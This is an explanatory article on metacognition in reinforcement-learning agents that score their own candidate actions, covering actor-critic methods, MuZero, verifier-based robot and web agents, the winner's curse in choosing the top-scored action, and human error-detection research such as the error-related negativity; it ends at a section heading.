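# Metacognition in reinforcement-learning agents that evaluate their own candidate actions, and what it means for transparency

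## Background: how these agents decide, and what psychologists call metacognition

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student does both when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some agents generate several candidate actions, predict how much reward each would bring, and use those predictions to pick one. Schaeffer (2021) argued in *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines* that an agent of this kind has a form of metacognition, because it can detect, before getting any feedback from the environment, that its own action was a poor one.

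### States, actions and values

Take a delivery robot at a junction in a warehouse, with a parcel for the loading bay. The situation it is in is the state, s. It has three possible actions, a: the left, the middle and the right route. After each step the environment supplies a reward, which is just a number: here −1 for every minute on the way and +20 on delivery. Training pushes the agent towards a high return, the sum of all rewards from the present moment t onwards:

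G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the robot γ is 1, so its returns are plain sums. The left route takes eight minutes and yields a return of 12. The middle route has a fire door that is shut on half of all trips. It takes four minutes and yields 16 if the door is open, or takes sixteen minutes and yields 4 if it is shut. The right route takes eighteen minutes and yields 2.

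A policy, π, is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Suppose that the robot is halfway through its training and goes left with probability 0.5, takes the middle route with probability 0.3 and goes right with probability 0.2. The standard textbook of the field, Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, defines two kinds of value relative to such a policy. The action value, Q, is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. The state value, V, is the expected return from the state when the policy makes the choice as well:

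Q(s, a) = E[G(t) | state s, action a]

V(s) = E[G(t) | state s] = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. At the junction, V is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 9.4. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

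| Route | Probability under the policy | Q | Advantage (Q − 9.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 12 | +2.6 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 10 | +0.6 |
| Right | 0.2 | 2 | −7.4 |

The middle route has a positive advantage even though the left one is better, because advantage compares an action with what the agent usually does, not with the best it could do. If further training makes the robot go left every time, V rises to 12 and the advantage of the middle route drops to −2, though the route itself hasn't changed. A negative advantage therefore depends on the agent's current habits as well as the action, which matters if it is to be read as a sign of error.

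An agent has to estimate these numbers, typically by moving an old estimate some fraction of the way towards each new result. If the robot's estimate for the middle route is 10, the door is shut, the return is 4 and the fraction is 0.2, the new estimate is 10 + 0.2 × (4 − 10) = 8.8. Learning this way is slow because rewards are evaluative. As Sutton and Barto put it, they indicate how good the chosen action was but not whether it was the best one available. In an experiment in their textbook, they generated 2,000 random problems with ten actions each and ran an agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first tries of the best action had given poor rewards, so its estimate for that action was too low and it never tried it again.

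### Why an agent has both an actor and a critic

With three routes, the robot could choose without a separate policy by looking up the three Q values and taking the largest. Schaeffer explains why this stops working on harder problems. Q gives the value of a single action, so finding the best action means scoring them all. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million possible actions at every moment, and real joints move continuously. Generating language has the same problem.

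The alternative is to learn the policy directly. For a continuous action, such as a wheel speed, a network can take in the state and output the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the agent draws a speed. It then needs no list of actions and no scores. The drawback is that the basic method learns slowly. It raises the probability of whatever action the agent took in proportion to the return that followed, and returns are noisy. On the middle route, the robot gets 16 one day and 4 the next for the same decision. All its returns are also positive, so even a trip along the bad right-hand route makes that route a little more probable. The larger increases for the left route win out only after very many trips.

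A second learned component, which predicts the return, cures much of this. Subtract the prediction of 9.4 from the return and a trip along the right route counts as −7.4, which lowers its probability at once. Schaeffer sets out the statistics. Replace the return G with

G′ = G − β(Q − E[Q])

where Q is the prediction and β a constant. The average of G′ equals the average of G, so learning still heads in the same direction. With the best choice of β, the variance of G′ is 1 − ρ² times that of G, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and return. A predictor that correlates 0.8 with the actual returns removes 64 per cent of the variance. It also tends to be ready early, since judging an action is an easier problem than finding a good one. That asymmetry carries much of Schaeffer's argument: if judging is easier to learn than choosing, then for part of its training an agent may contain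 better information about its actions than its choices reflect.

The policy in such a pair is the actor and the predictor is the critic. One step of the simplest actor-critic method in Sutton and Barto runs as follows. The actor draws an action from the policy, and the agent carries it out. The environment supplies a reward R and a new state s′. The critic's estimates for the old and the new state then give an error term,

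δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

and this single number adjusts both the critic's prediction and the actor's probabilities. Say the robot turns right. A minute later it has a reward of −1 and is in a corridor from which the expected return is 3, so δ = −1 + 3 − 9.4 = −7.4.

That figure equals the advantage of turning right, but it is available only after the robot has moved and observed the corridor. An ordinary actor-critic agent uses its critic only after acting, and the critic "serves no purpose other than to help the policy learn faster", in Schaeffer's words. Deleting it after training would not change the probabilities with which the robot chooses its routes. Many critics could not compare routes anyway, because they estimate only V and take no action as input. Others estimate Q or the advantage, as the textbook chapter *Actor-Critic Methods* notes, and could in principle score an action before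 the agent takes it. Schaeffer's Metacognitive Actor-Critic uses its critic in this way.

### Monitoring, control and judgements about decisions

The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, explained metacognition by dividing cognition into two levels. The object level does the ordinary work, such as memorising a word or picking a route. The meta-level contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level and changes the meta-level's model. In control, information flows the other way and makes the object level start, continue or stop an action. Control alone brings no information back to the meta-level, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring.

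The relation must be asymmetric, with the meta-level modeling the object level but not the reverse. Nelson and Narens distinguish it from arrangements that lack either this asymmetry or control. When two department chairmen tell each other about their departments, neither is "meta" to the other. A spy who learns everything about a system but can't change anything in it has monitoring without control.

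Their recurring example is a student preparing for an exam. She sets a level of mastery to aim for, studies an item, judges how well she now knows it, and either keeps studying it or moves to the next. Her judgement guides what she does even when it is badly wrong. In an earlier experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and the students later recalled 49 per cent of the items. An agent can therefore have a complete loop of monitoring and control that works poorly, so poor accuracy alone doesn't show that the loop is missing.

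Nelson and Narens also separate judgements by when they occur. Forward-looking judgements include predicting that an item will be hard to learn, and backward-looking ones include confidence in an answer already given. Three of the forward-looking kinds correlated only weakly with one another, so people do not base them all on a single internal measure. The difference in timing is at least as important for a machine, because scoring an action before taking it can serve quite a different purpose from judging it afterwards.

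Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, draw a similar two-level distinction between a first-order choice and a second-order estimate of confidence in it. In their example, a cyclist on a winding lane in the rain makes a decision by steering into a bend, and the immediate sense of having steered badly is a judgement about that decision. For the robot, "go left" is a decision, and "left was probably the right choice" is a judgement about it. Experimenters measure such judgements by asking for a confidence rating, by letting subjects bet on having been right, or by offering a smaller but certain reward to subjects who would rather not stand by their answer. This last method also works with monkeys.

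### A word with many uses

Machine-learning authors use the term more loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and found no agreed definition. Many papers use "metacognition" to mean that a model reviews and revises its answer. Others mean the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations, or a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. One of the stricter proposals in the survey requires a model to verifiably change strategy when the constraints of a task change. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues likewise find the word used for everything from calibrated confidence scores to written reflections on an output. They suggest asking of each finding what the system monitors, how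 anyone knows, and whether the result controls what the system does next.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. This resembles Nelson and Narens's account, but the proposal deliberately considers only what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so, whereas Nelson and Narens describe an internal arrangement of levels and the information that flows between them. An agent with a separate critic might have that arrangement and still do badly on the proposal's tests, while a single network with no visible division might do well on them.

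Agents that score their own candidate actions therefore raise three questions. The first is whether the scoring is metacognition, in which one process monitors and controls another, or only part of how the agent chooses. The second is whether it resembles human metacognition, in which people hold graded confidence in their decisions and often notice their mistakes without being told. The third is whether having the scores makes it easier to predict or explain what the agent does. Psychology offers a precedent for caution on this third question. Nelson and Narens preferred to study introspection as a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to find out what it shows correctly and where it distorts, rather than treat people's reports about their own minds as a clear view of what goes on inside.

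## Agents that draw candidate actions, score them and choose

In Schaeffer's Metacognitive Actor-Critic, the critic scores candidate actions before the agent acts, and each score influences which action the actor proposes next. Most current agents instead draw all their candidates at once and execute the one with the best score.

### The Metacognitive Actor-Critic, step by step

Each time it has to act, the agent goes through this loop:

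1. The environment supplies the state s, and the critic computes V(s).
2. The actor forms a policy for s and draws a candidate action from it. The agent does not carry the action out yet.
3. The critic predicts the candidate's action value, Q(s, a).
4. The agent adds the candidate and its score to a list. The actor then forms a new policy, which takes this list as input along with the state, and draws another candidate.
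5. The agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until it is satisfied or until time pressure forces it to act.
6. It executes one of the candidates on the list, for instance the one with the highest score.

Suppose a delivery robot is heading into a bend and has to pick a speed, and V is 5.0. The actor draws 2.0 metres per second. The critic scores this at 4.2, an advantage of −0.8. With that score on the list, the actor's next policy favours lower speeds. The actor draws 1.2 metres per second, which scores 6.1, and then 0.9, which scores 5.7. If time is now up, the robot takes the bend at 1.2 metres per second.

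If the robot had had less time, it might have entered the bend at 2.0 metres per second before the critic finished scoring that first candidate. The score of 4.2 would have come too late to change the action, but the agent could still have used it to recognise the action as poor before getting any feedback from the bend. Schaeffer's experiment covered only this hurried case, with one candidate per decision. Schaeffer writes in an online summary that the agent can sometimes correct its mistakes as well as detect them, but an agent with a single candidate has no other action to switch to.

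The proposal also leaves parts of the loop unspecified. According to the text, the agent can stop when it is "satisfied", but the pseudocode runs a fixed number of rounds. Schaeffer leaves the question of how the actor should use the list to future work.

The loop also changes what a negative advantage means, because advantage depends on how the agent usually acts. If the agent regularly executes the best of three candidates and the critic learns V from the resulting returns, V will rise towards the typical value of the chosen candidate. At the bend, V might rise to 6.0. The candidate that scored 5.7 would then have a negative advantage, and so would most first proposals, including sensible ones.

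### The parallel with Bayesian optimisation

Schaeffer compares the loop to Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of something when every test takes a lot of time or money. Say an engineer wants the oven temperature that makes a glue strongest, and each test takes a day. She fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to the results so far. It predicts the glue's strength at every temperature, with a margin of error. A rule called the acquisition function uses these predictions to pick the next temperature to test, typically one with a high predicted strength or a wide margin of error. She runs the test, refits the surrogate and repeats.

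The agent optimises its choice of action by looking for the action a with the highest Q in state s, or argmax_a Q(s, a). The critic corresponds to the surrogate, and the actor corresponds to the acquisition function.

The parallel helps explain how the actor might search, but it is a loose one. The engineer gets a real measurement in every round, while the agent gets one only when it finally acts. Until then the critic doesn't change, so it gives the same speed the same score every time. More rounds can therefore make up for a poor actor but not for a poor critic. The engineer's surrogate also provides margins of error, while Schaeffer's critic outputs a single number, so the actor cannot distinguish a well-founded 6.1 from a guess.

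### MuZero: candidates inside a search tree

DeepMind's program MuZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without prior knowledge of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it scores a move by simulating what might follow. MuZero has three learned components. One turns the observations so far into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The last takes an internal state and outputs a policy and a state value. The internal states need not resemble a board, as long as the rewards, policies and values that MuZero predicts from them are accurate.

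MuZero builds a tree of possible futures through many short simulations, each with three stages. In selection, the simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree, taking at each state the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, n is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all actions in the state. P is the probability that the policy gives the action, and c is a factor of about 1.25 that grows very slowly. In expansion, the simulation reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, adds it, and obtains a policy and a value for it. In backup, MuZero works back along the path, using that value and the rewards predicted on the way to update the averages and counts.

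The second term of the formula raises the scores of actions that have had few visits, so the search keeps trying them. Suppose a state has had 100 simulations. Move A has an average of 0.6, a policy probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, which gives it a score of 0.68. Move B has an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 4 visits, which gives it a score of 1.25, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average is still 0.5 after 20 visits, its score will have dropped to 0.69, about the same as A's.

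MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game. It then samples its real move, with each move's probability depending on how many simulations tried it. Early scores steer later simulations, much as in the Metacognitive Actor-Critic, but the number of simulations is fixed in advance.

Training also pushes MuZero's policy towards the moves that the search favoured. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained policy played Atari games well with a single simulation, which is practically no search. Schaeffer's argument relies on a critic that has learned things the actor has not, but that gap should shrink as the actor learns from choices made with the critic's help.

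The original MuZero lists every action at each state, 362 of them in Go. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws K actions from the policy at each new state and searches only among these. The draw already favours actions to which the policy gives high probability, so the selection formula must not count that preference again. The simplest version avoids this by giving every draw the same weight. In Go, the program came close to the full search with 50 actions. In Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, three were enough but two were not. These comparisons rest on one training run per setting. The method also controlled a simulated humanoid with 56 action dimensions, where listing every action would be impossible.

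Sampled MuZero draws all K candidate actions for a state before scoring any of them. The scores redirect the search among these actions but can't add a new one. Hubert and colleagues mention progressive widening, which would draw more actions at frequently visited states, only as a possibility.

### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log of past behaviour, because letting an untrained agent experiment may be too slow or dangerous. The log records the consequences of only some actions, so the critic has to extrapolate the value of the rest. An agent that searches all possible actions for the highest Q will tend to find those whose values the critic overestimates most.

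Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) limits its candidates to actions similar to those in the logged data. It trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions, draws n candidates from it, shifts each one slightly, and executes the one with the highest Q-value. In the notation of *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the chosen action is argmax Q(s, aⱼ + ξ(s, aⱼ)), where ξ is the small learned shift. *EMaQ* (2020) drops the shift, so every candidate comes directly from the imitation model.

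The number of candidates then controls how far the agent departs from the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) gives the training target of EMaQ as

r + γ · E[max Q(s′, aᵢ)], with the maximum over N candidates aᵢ

With N = 1 there is nothing to choose from, and Q describes the behaviour in the log. As N grows, Q approaches the value of the best action that the log supports. The critic therefore learns partly from the winning score, so any error in that score will spread to other states.

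### Robot and language agents that generate and rank

Since 2025 the same method has become common in robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a short sequence of arm movements. Engineers usually train it to imitate demonstrations, which teaches it what people tend to do but not which of several plausible movements will succeed. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the general remedy, in which the model is left unchanged and proposes N movement sequences, a learned verifier scores each one, and the robot executes the sequence with the highest score.

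N can be as small as two. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws two candidates and includes a control in which the robot picks one of them at random. A random pick from two independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so any improvement over the control must come from the scores.

The scores measure different things. *VeriSpace* (2026) uses a verifier that assesses whether a movement is spatially accurate and whether it brings the task closer to completion. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) compares the outcomes that learned world models predict for each candidate. The verifier in *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) learned to prefer movements close to those recorded in successful attempts, so its score measures resemblance to those movements and only indirectly the chance of success. The critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*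 (2025) is a language model that writes a reasoned critique of an action instead of outputting a number as other critics do.

Some of these scores cannot be used in Schaeffer's test for a bad action. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) describes a search agent that draws ten candidates per step, either queries or final answers. Its critic was trained on pairs of actions, and the training objective depends only on the difference between their two scores. Adding 100 to every score in a state would therefore leave the objective unchanged. The critic can rank the ten candidates, but it has no counterpart to V, so its scores cannot show whether all ten are bad.

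Language agents also draw candidates, since the possible text outputs are unlimited, as *QLASS* (2025) points out. Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026), in *Best-of-Q*, built such an agent for tasks on live websites. A vision-language model reads the screen and proposes three actions, such as clicking or typing, and a small separate network estimates Q for each. The reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so Q is roughly the chance of success. With the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate rose from 38.8 to 55.7 per cent. With the much stronger GPT-4.1, it rose from 82.4 to 88.8 per cent, while picking one of the three proposals at random lowered it to 72.1 per cent.

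To find out what went wrong, Biré and colleagues also examined a flight-booking task at which the smaller agent always failed, using a successful run by GPT-4.1 to define the correct action at each step. In half of the steps, none of the three candidates was correct. In 13.6 per cent the critic picked the correct one, and in 36.2 per cent it passed over a correct candidate for a worse one. They conclude that the proposals are the main bottleneck. But the critic also looks poor here, because it chose a correct candidate only 27 per cent of the time when one was available, and choosing at random among three would give about 33 per cent if only one was correct. This is a single task, selected because the agent failed at it, so the result is weak evidence about the critic's average quality. It does show that scoring can greatly improve an agent's overall performance and still mislead it throughout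 a particular task.

A few robot agents use their evaluations to change the actions they propose. The scorer in *RoVer* (2025), for example, outputs both a score and a direction in which to change the action to improve it. *RoboMonkey* (2025) uses a first batch of actions to define the distribution for a second, but it scores only the second batch, so no score influences a proposal. *ForkCast* (2026) lets the robot carry out its original action, look at the scene from another viewpoint first, or plan a new approach, and the robot takes the option with the best predicted progress.

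| Agent | What it scores | What supplies the score | Do early scores change later candidates? | Does the agent decide when to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive Actor-Critic | Single actions, one after another | Learned Q | Yes, through the actor's next policy | Yes in the description, no in the pseudocode |
| MuZero | Sequences of actions | Rewards and values from a learned model | Yes, they steer later simulations | No, 800 or 50 simulations |
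| Sampled MuZero | Sequences built from K sampled actions per state | The same | They steer the search but add no new actions | No |
| BCQ and EMaQ | Actions similar to logged ones | Learned Q | No | No |
| Best-of-Q | Three proposed web actions | Learned Q | No | No |
| Robot agents with a verifier | N short movement sequences | Learned verifier | Usually not | No |
| ForkCast | Acting now, looking again, replanning | Predicted progress | No | No, but it can choose to look again or replan |

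Only the Metacognitive Actor-Critic has a "yes" in both of the last two columns, but it is also the only one whose designer did not test the full loop. Systems that learn when to stop computing come from a different line of research.

### Why the winning score is too high

*JevVLA* (2026) publishes the scores behind individual robot decisions, measured relative to the robot's original proposal. In one simulated task, placing orange blocks in a pink bowl, four alternatives scored +0.207, +0.042, −0.077 and −0.154. The robot chose the first and completed the task, which its original proposal had failed to do. In another task, which required a white bowl, the chosen alternative scored +0.373, higher than in the successful case, but the robot picked a yellow bowl and failed.

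Even a critic whose errors average out to zero can be expected to overrate the action it scores highest. Suppose that ten candidates are equally good and that the critic's score for each has an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the most favorable error gets the highest score, which is too high by 1.54 on average. The average excess is 0.56 with two candidates and 2.51 with a hundred. It grows without limit as candidates are added, but slowly, because it can never exceed √(2 ln N) for N candidates, a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states.

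In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead in score is real and the rest is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the split and traces the effect to earlier work on the "optimizer's curse". Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and κ the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, where N is the number of candidates (κ is 1.54 for ten). On average, the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's by σκ. Of this lead, h²σκ is real and (1 − h²)σκ is error. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then σ is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The winner of ten candidates then scores, on average, 2.18 above the average candidate but is only 1.09 better.

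So the Metacognitive Actor-Critic's 6.1 at the bend is probably too high, and so is the advantage of +1.1. An agent that executes its top-scored candidate will miss some of its own errors, because choosing the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high. Stopping at the first candidate with a positive advantage doesn't avoid the problem. *The Winner's Curse* works out the case of a single candidate whose true effect is −1 and whose score has a random error of standard deviation 1. When the score is above zero and the agent accepts the candidate, the score is too high by 1.53 on average.

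A critic may also be systematically wrong about certain actions, which is worse than making independent random errors. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) shows that a bias of up to B in each score can reverse the order of two actions whose true values differ by no more than 2B. If the scores of 6.1 and 5.7 were the true values, underestimating the first by 0.2 and overestimating the second by 0.2 would make them equal, and more data of the same kind would not remove these biases.

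In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) let a critic choose among movements proposed by a robot model called MolmoAct2. The success rate fell from 75.4 to 10.4 per cent on one set of simulated tasks and from 83.0 to 1.0 per cent on another. With a smaller model, SmolVLA, the same procedure changed the success rate by no more than 1.4 percentage points in either direction. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimisation. In their account, every candidate came from the robot's own policy, but the critic was reliable only for the kinds of movement that its training data covered well.

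Drawing more candidates makes such failures worse. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) uses a small artificial problem in which the exact value of every action is known, and includes some candidates outside the range of the training data. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen action's score kept rising, but its true value fell when the critic was trained by contrastive learning, which teaches critics to match actions with the goals they lead to. A critic trained to predict Q in the usual way did much better.

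A scorer that is accurate on a standard test may still fail when a planner uses it to choose actions. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a scorer that worked from camera images ranked unseen pairs about as well as one that had access to the exact state (0.87 against 0.88). Yet when a planner searched hard for actions that the image-based scorer rated highly, a simulated robot opened a drawer in only one run out of ten. Standard tests use ordinary examples, so they can miss the rare scoring errors that such a search finds.

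Designers have several defences. One is to train the verifier on more data. *Goodhart in the Planner* reports that with a verifier trained on 500 pairs, selecting from 16 candidates earned a return of 530 on the drawer task, against 755 for a single candidate without selection. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat the single candidate at every number of candidates tested. Drawing fewer candidates also helps and may sacrifice little performance, since Best-of-Q gained nothing from going from three candidates to five or eight. BCQ and EMaQ exclude unfamiliar candidates, while pessimistic selection, the remedy in *From Curiosity to Caution*, admits them but lowers their scores.

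Repeated evaluation reduces random errors. In MuZero, a move that looks good by luck gets more simulations, and their results pull its average back towards the model's general estimate. Double DQN, which Bista (2026) presents in *Reinforcement Learning*, addresses the inflated targets that critics learn from. One network picks the highest-scoring action and a second network scores it, so a lucky error in the first network no longer raises the score.

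The formula for the optimizer's curse also suggests multiplying the winner's lead by h² as a simple correction. In the example with ten candidates, this reduces the lead from 2.18 to 1.09. If all scores are equally noisy, this doesn't change their order, so the agent acts as before. The correction matters only when the agent or an observer reads the score as a forecast of how well the action will turn out.

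## Error detection without feedback

A person typing quickly can know she has hit a wrong key before she looks at the screen, which means her brain has detected the error without being told. In one of the earliest theories of error detection, the brain stores the correct response and compares it with the one the person makes. LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, ask why a brain that already has the correct response wouldn't produce it. Schaeffer quotes a researcher who made a similar objection to a much later theory: "When should the left hand not tell the right hand what it knows?!?"

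Perhaps a decision uses all the information available at the time, and the information that reveals an error arrives too late. The psychologist Rabbitt, whose experiments on errors began in the 1960s, compared a decision to a vote in a committee. Someone in a hurry acts on the first votes, and later votes show that the early majority was wrong. In the evidence Yeung and Summerfield review for this view, people notice fewer of their errors when the stimulus is very brief, which leaves them less to process after responding, and when the next stimulus follows quickly.

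People sometimes correct an error without noticing it, so a quick correction doesn't show that someone has judged her own decision. Corrections can come within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and people make them even when the experimenter has told them not to. Reporting an error is slower and voluntary.

### The error-related negativity

Much of the evidence comes from electrodes on the scalp. In a typical experiment, people press one key if the middle letter of a row is H and another if it is S, ignoring the letters on either side. When they have to hurry, they make many errors on rows such as SHS. Recordings averaged over many errors show a negative voltage over the front and centre of the head within about 100 milliseconds of the wrong key press. Researchers call this the error-related negativity, or ERN. Its likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface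 of the frontal lobes. Falkenstein and colleagues described the ERN in 1990. Gehring, Goss and colleagues (1993), in *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, found that it is larger when people prioritise accuracy than when they prioritise speed.

According to Holroyd and colleagues (2004), early investigators were intrigued that the signal begins before the overt error, as if the brain registered the mistake while making it. This timing rules out feedback from the outside world but not Rabbitt's late votes, because the brain is still processing the letters when the finger starts to move.

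An ERN also does not show that the person knows about the error. Yeung and Summerfield describe experiments in which people had to look away from a target and sometimes looked at it by mistake. Participants corrected all these errors but noticed only half, and the ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed the error. A later positive wave, the error positivity or Pe, appeared reliably only with the errors they noticed. In another experiment, the size of the Pe, but not of the ERN, varied with how sure people were that they had answered wrongly. LoTemplio and colleagues point out that some studies find a link between the ERN and awareness, so the matter is still in dispute.

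One explanation of the ERN is the conflict-monitoring theory of Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in which the brain measures only how strongly two incompatible responses are active at the same time. In the computer model, conflict is proportional to the product of the two activations, so activations of 0.4 and 0.4 produce more conflict (a product of 0.16) than 0.7 and 0.1 (0.07). After a hasty error, continued processing of the letters activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active, and conflict rises. A monitor of this kind could signal a likely error without a stored correct answer or any other information about which response was right.

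Holroyd and Coles (2002) proposed instead that the ERN comes from a reinforcement-learning system that uses dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In their theory, the signal occurs when events turn out worse than expected. Only the experimenter's feedback can trigger it while someone is still learning which key goes with which stimulus, but once they have learned the rule, the wrong key press triggers it directly. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) describes the model as learning values for combinations of stimulus and response, with a bad combination having a negative value as soon as it occurs.

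This is close to Schaeffer's suggestion that the ERN corresponds to Q − V, the advantage of the chosen action. Schaeffer argues that the earlier model differs because it compares the values of successive states and therefore needs new input to detect an error. But if the person's own response is part of the state, as in Fleming and Daw's description, the new input need not come from outside, and the two proposals may differ less than Schaeffer suggests.

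Neither theory explains all the data. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out that Holroyd and Coles's model predicts no ERN after correct responses, yet a smaller negative wave often follows them. The model can explain this wave only if it is a different signal from the ERN. Conflict monitoring can explain it more easily, since correct responses may also involve conflict, but LoTemplio and colleagues report that many studies fail to find the wave. They also describe the evidence for a link with dopamine as mixed.

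A recent experiment suggests that part of the ERN is related to stopping the wrong movement. Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, measured how long 30 people held down each key. People released wrong keys sooner than correct ones (120 against 142 milliseconds). The ERN was larger for short wrong presses than for long ones (−4.18 against −1.16 microvolts) and peaked earlier. When Pfister and colleagues separated the activity that followed the press from that following the release, they found an ERN-like signal in both. A simulation of conflict monitoring reproduced only the signal at the press. They argue that reinforcement learning can't explain the signal at the release either, because the length of a key press carries no information about its outcome. If they are right, Q − V could match at most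 part of the ERN. The Pe might be a better counterpart for an internal score that supports explicit judgements, since it varies with people's confidence.

### When choice and confidence come apart

Schaeffer cites drug, lesion, brain-stimulation and psychiatric studies in which either choosing or judging was disturbed without the other. This shouldn't happen if both relied on exactly the same process, though the studies vary in quality.

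Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, gave 20 people propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of the chemical messenger noradrenaline, and gave another 20 a placebo. Participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots drifted left or right, then rated their confidence. Confidence separated correct answers from errors better in the propranolol group, mainly because these people were less confident when they were wrong. The program kept adjusting the difficulty to hold accuracy level, so the groups' equal accuracy is weak evidence that the drug left the judgments themselves unchanged. Better evidence is that both groups needed stimuli of about the same strength to reach that accuracy. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* reports that hydrocortisone, a stress hormone,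 has the opposite effect, making confidence track performance less well.

Brain damage can also affect confidence selectively. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex performed a perceptual task as well as before, but their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. Their confidence about their memory was intact, which is evidence against a single monitor for everything the brain does. Fleming and Daw report that inactivating part of the thalamus in monkeys made the animals choose a safe option more often without making their perceptual decisions worse.

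The evidence from magnetic stimulation is much weaker. Rounis and colleagues reported in 2010 that stimulating the prefrontal cortex impaired people's confidence judgements while their performance stayed constant. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues failed to find the effect in two experiments (*Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, 2017). Some of the original researchers criticised these experiments, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues rejected the criticisms (*Response to Ruby et al*, 2018). Schaeffer cites only the original result.

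Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) seems to fit the argument, because patients often recognise that a ritual such as repeated hand-washing is excessive and still can't stop. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) asked 24 patients and 25 other people to place a bucket on a ring where they expected a particle to land, and to rate their confidence before seeing it land. The particles clustered around a point that occasionally jumped elsewhere. After a miss, patients moved the bucket an average of 52 per cent of the way to where the particle had landed, while the others moved it 31 per cent. Patients overreacted to the latest particle, although their confidence fell after each jump and then recovered just as the other group's did. Vaghi and colleagues concluded that patients understand the situation accurately but make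 little use of that understanding when they act.

Later work has made this conclusion less certain. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* reports no weakened link between confidence and action in highly compulsive people, and cites two small studies of patients that also found none. It acknowledges that its sample may have been too small and that its task was different. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* (Hoven, Rouault and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons with healthy people suggest patients have lower confidence, so their confidence may not be intact. In any case, the bucket task measures confidence in a forecast, not whether people recognise an error they have just made.

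Schaeffer also relies on a statistical comparison between d′, which measures how well a person's choices distinguish two stimuli, and meta-d′, which expresses the quality of their confidence ratings in the same units. If the choices and ratings used the same evidence, meta-d′ could not exceed d′. In the pooled data that Schaeffer cites, it does so in about half of the participants. However, if the two quantities were equal in everyone, random measurement error alone would produce about the same proportion. Fleming and Daw acknowledge that other researchers attribute such values to estimation error, but consider them too common to dismiss.

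### Fleming and Daw's three models

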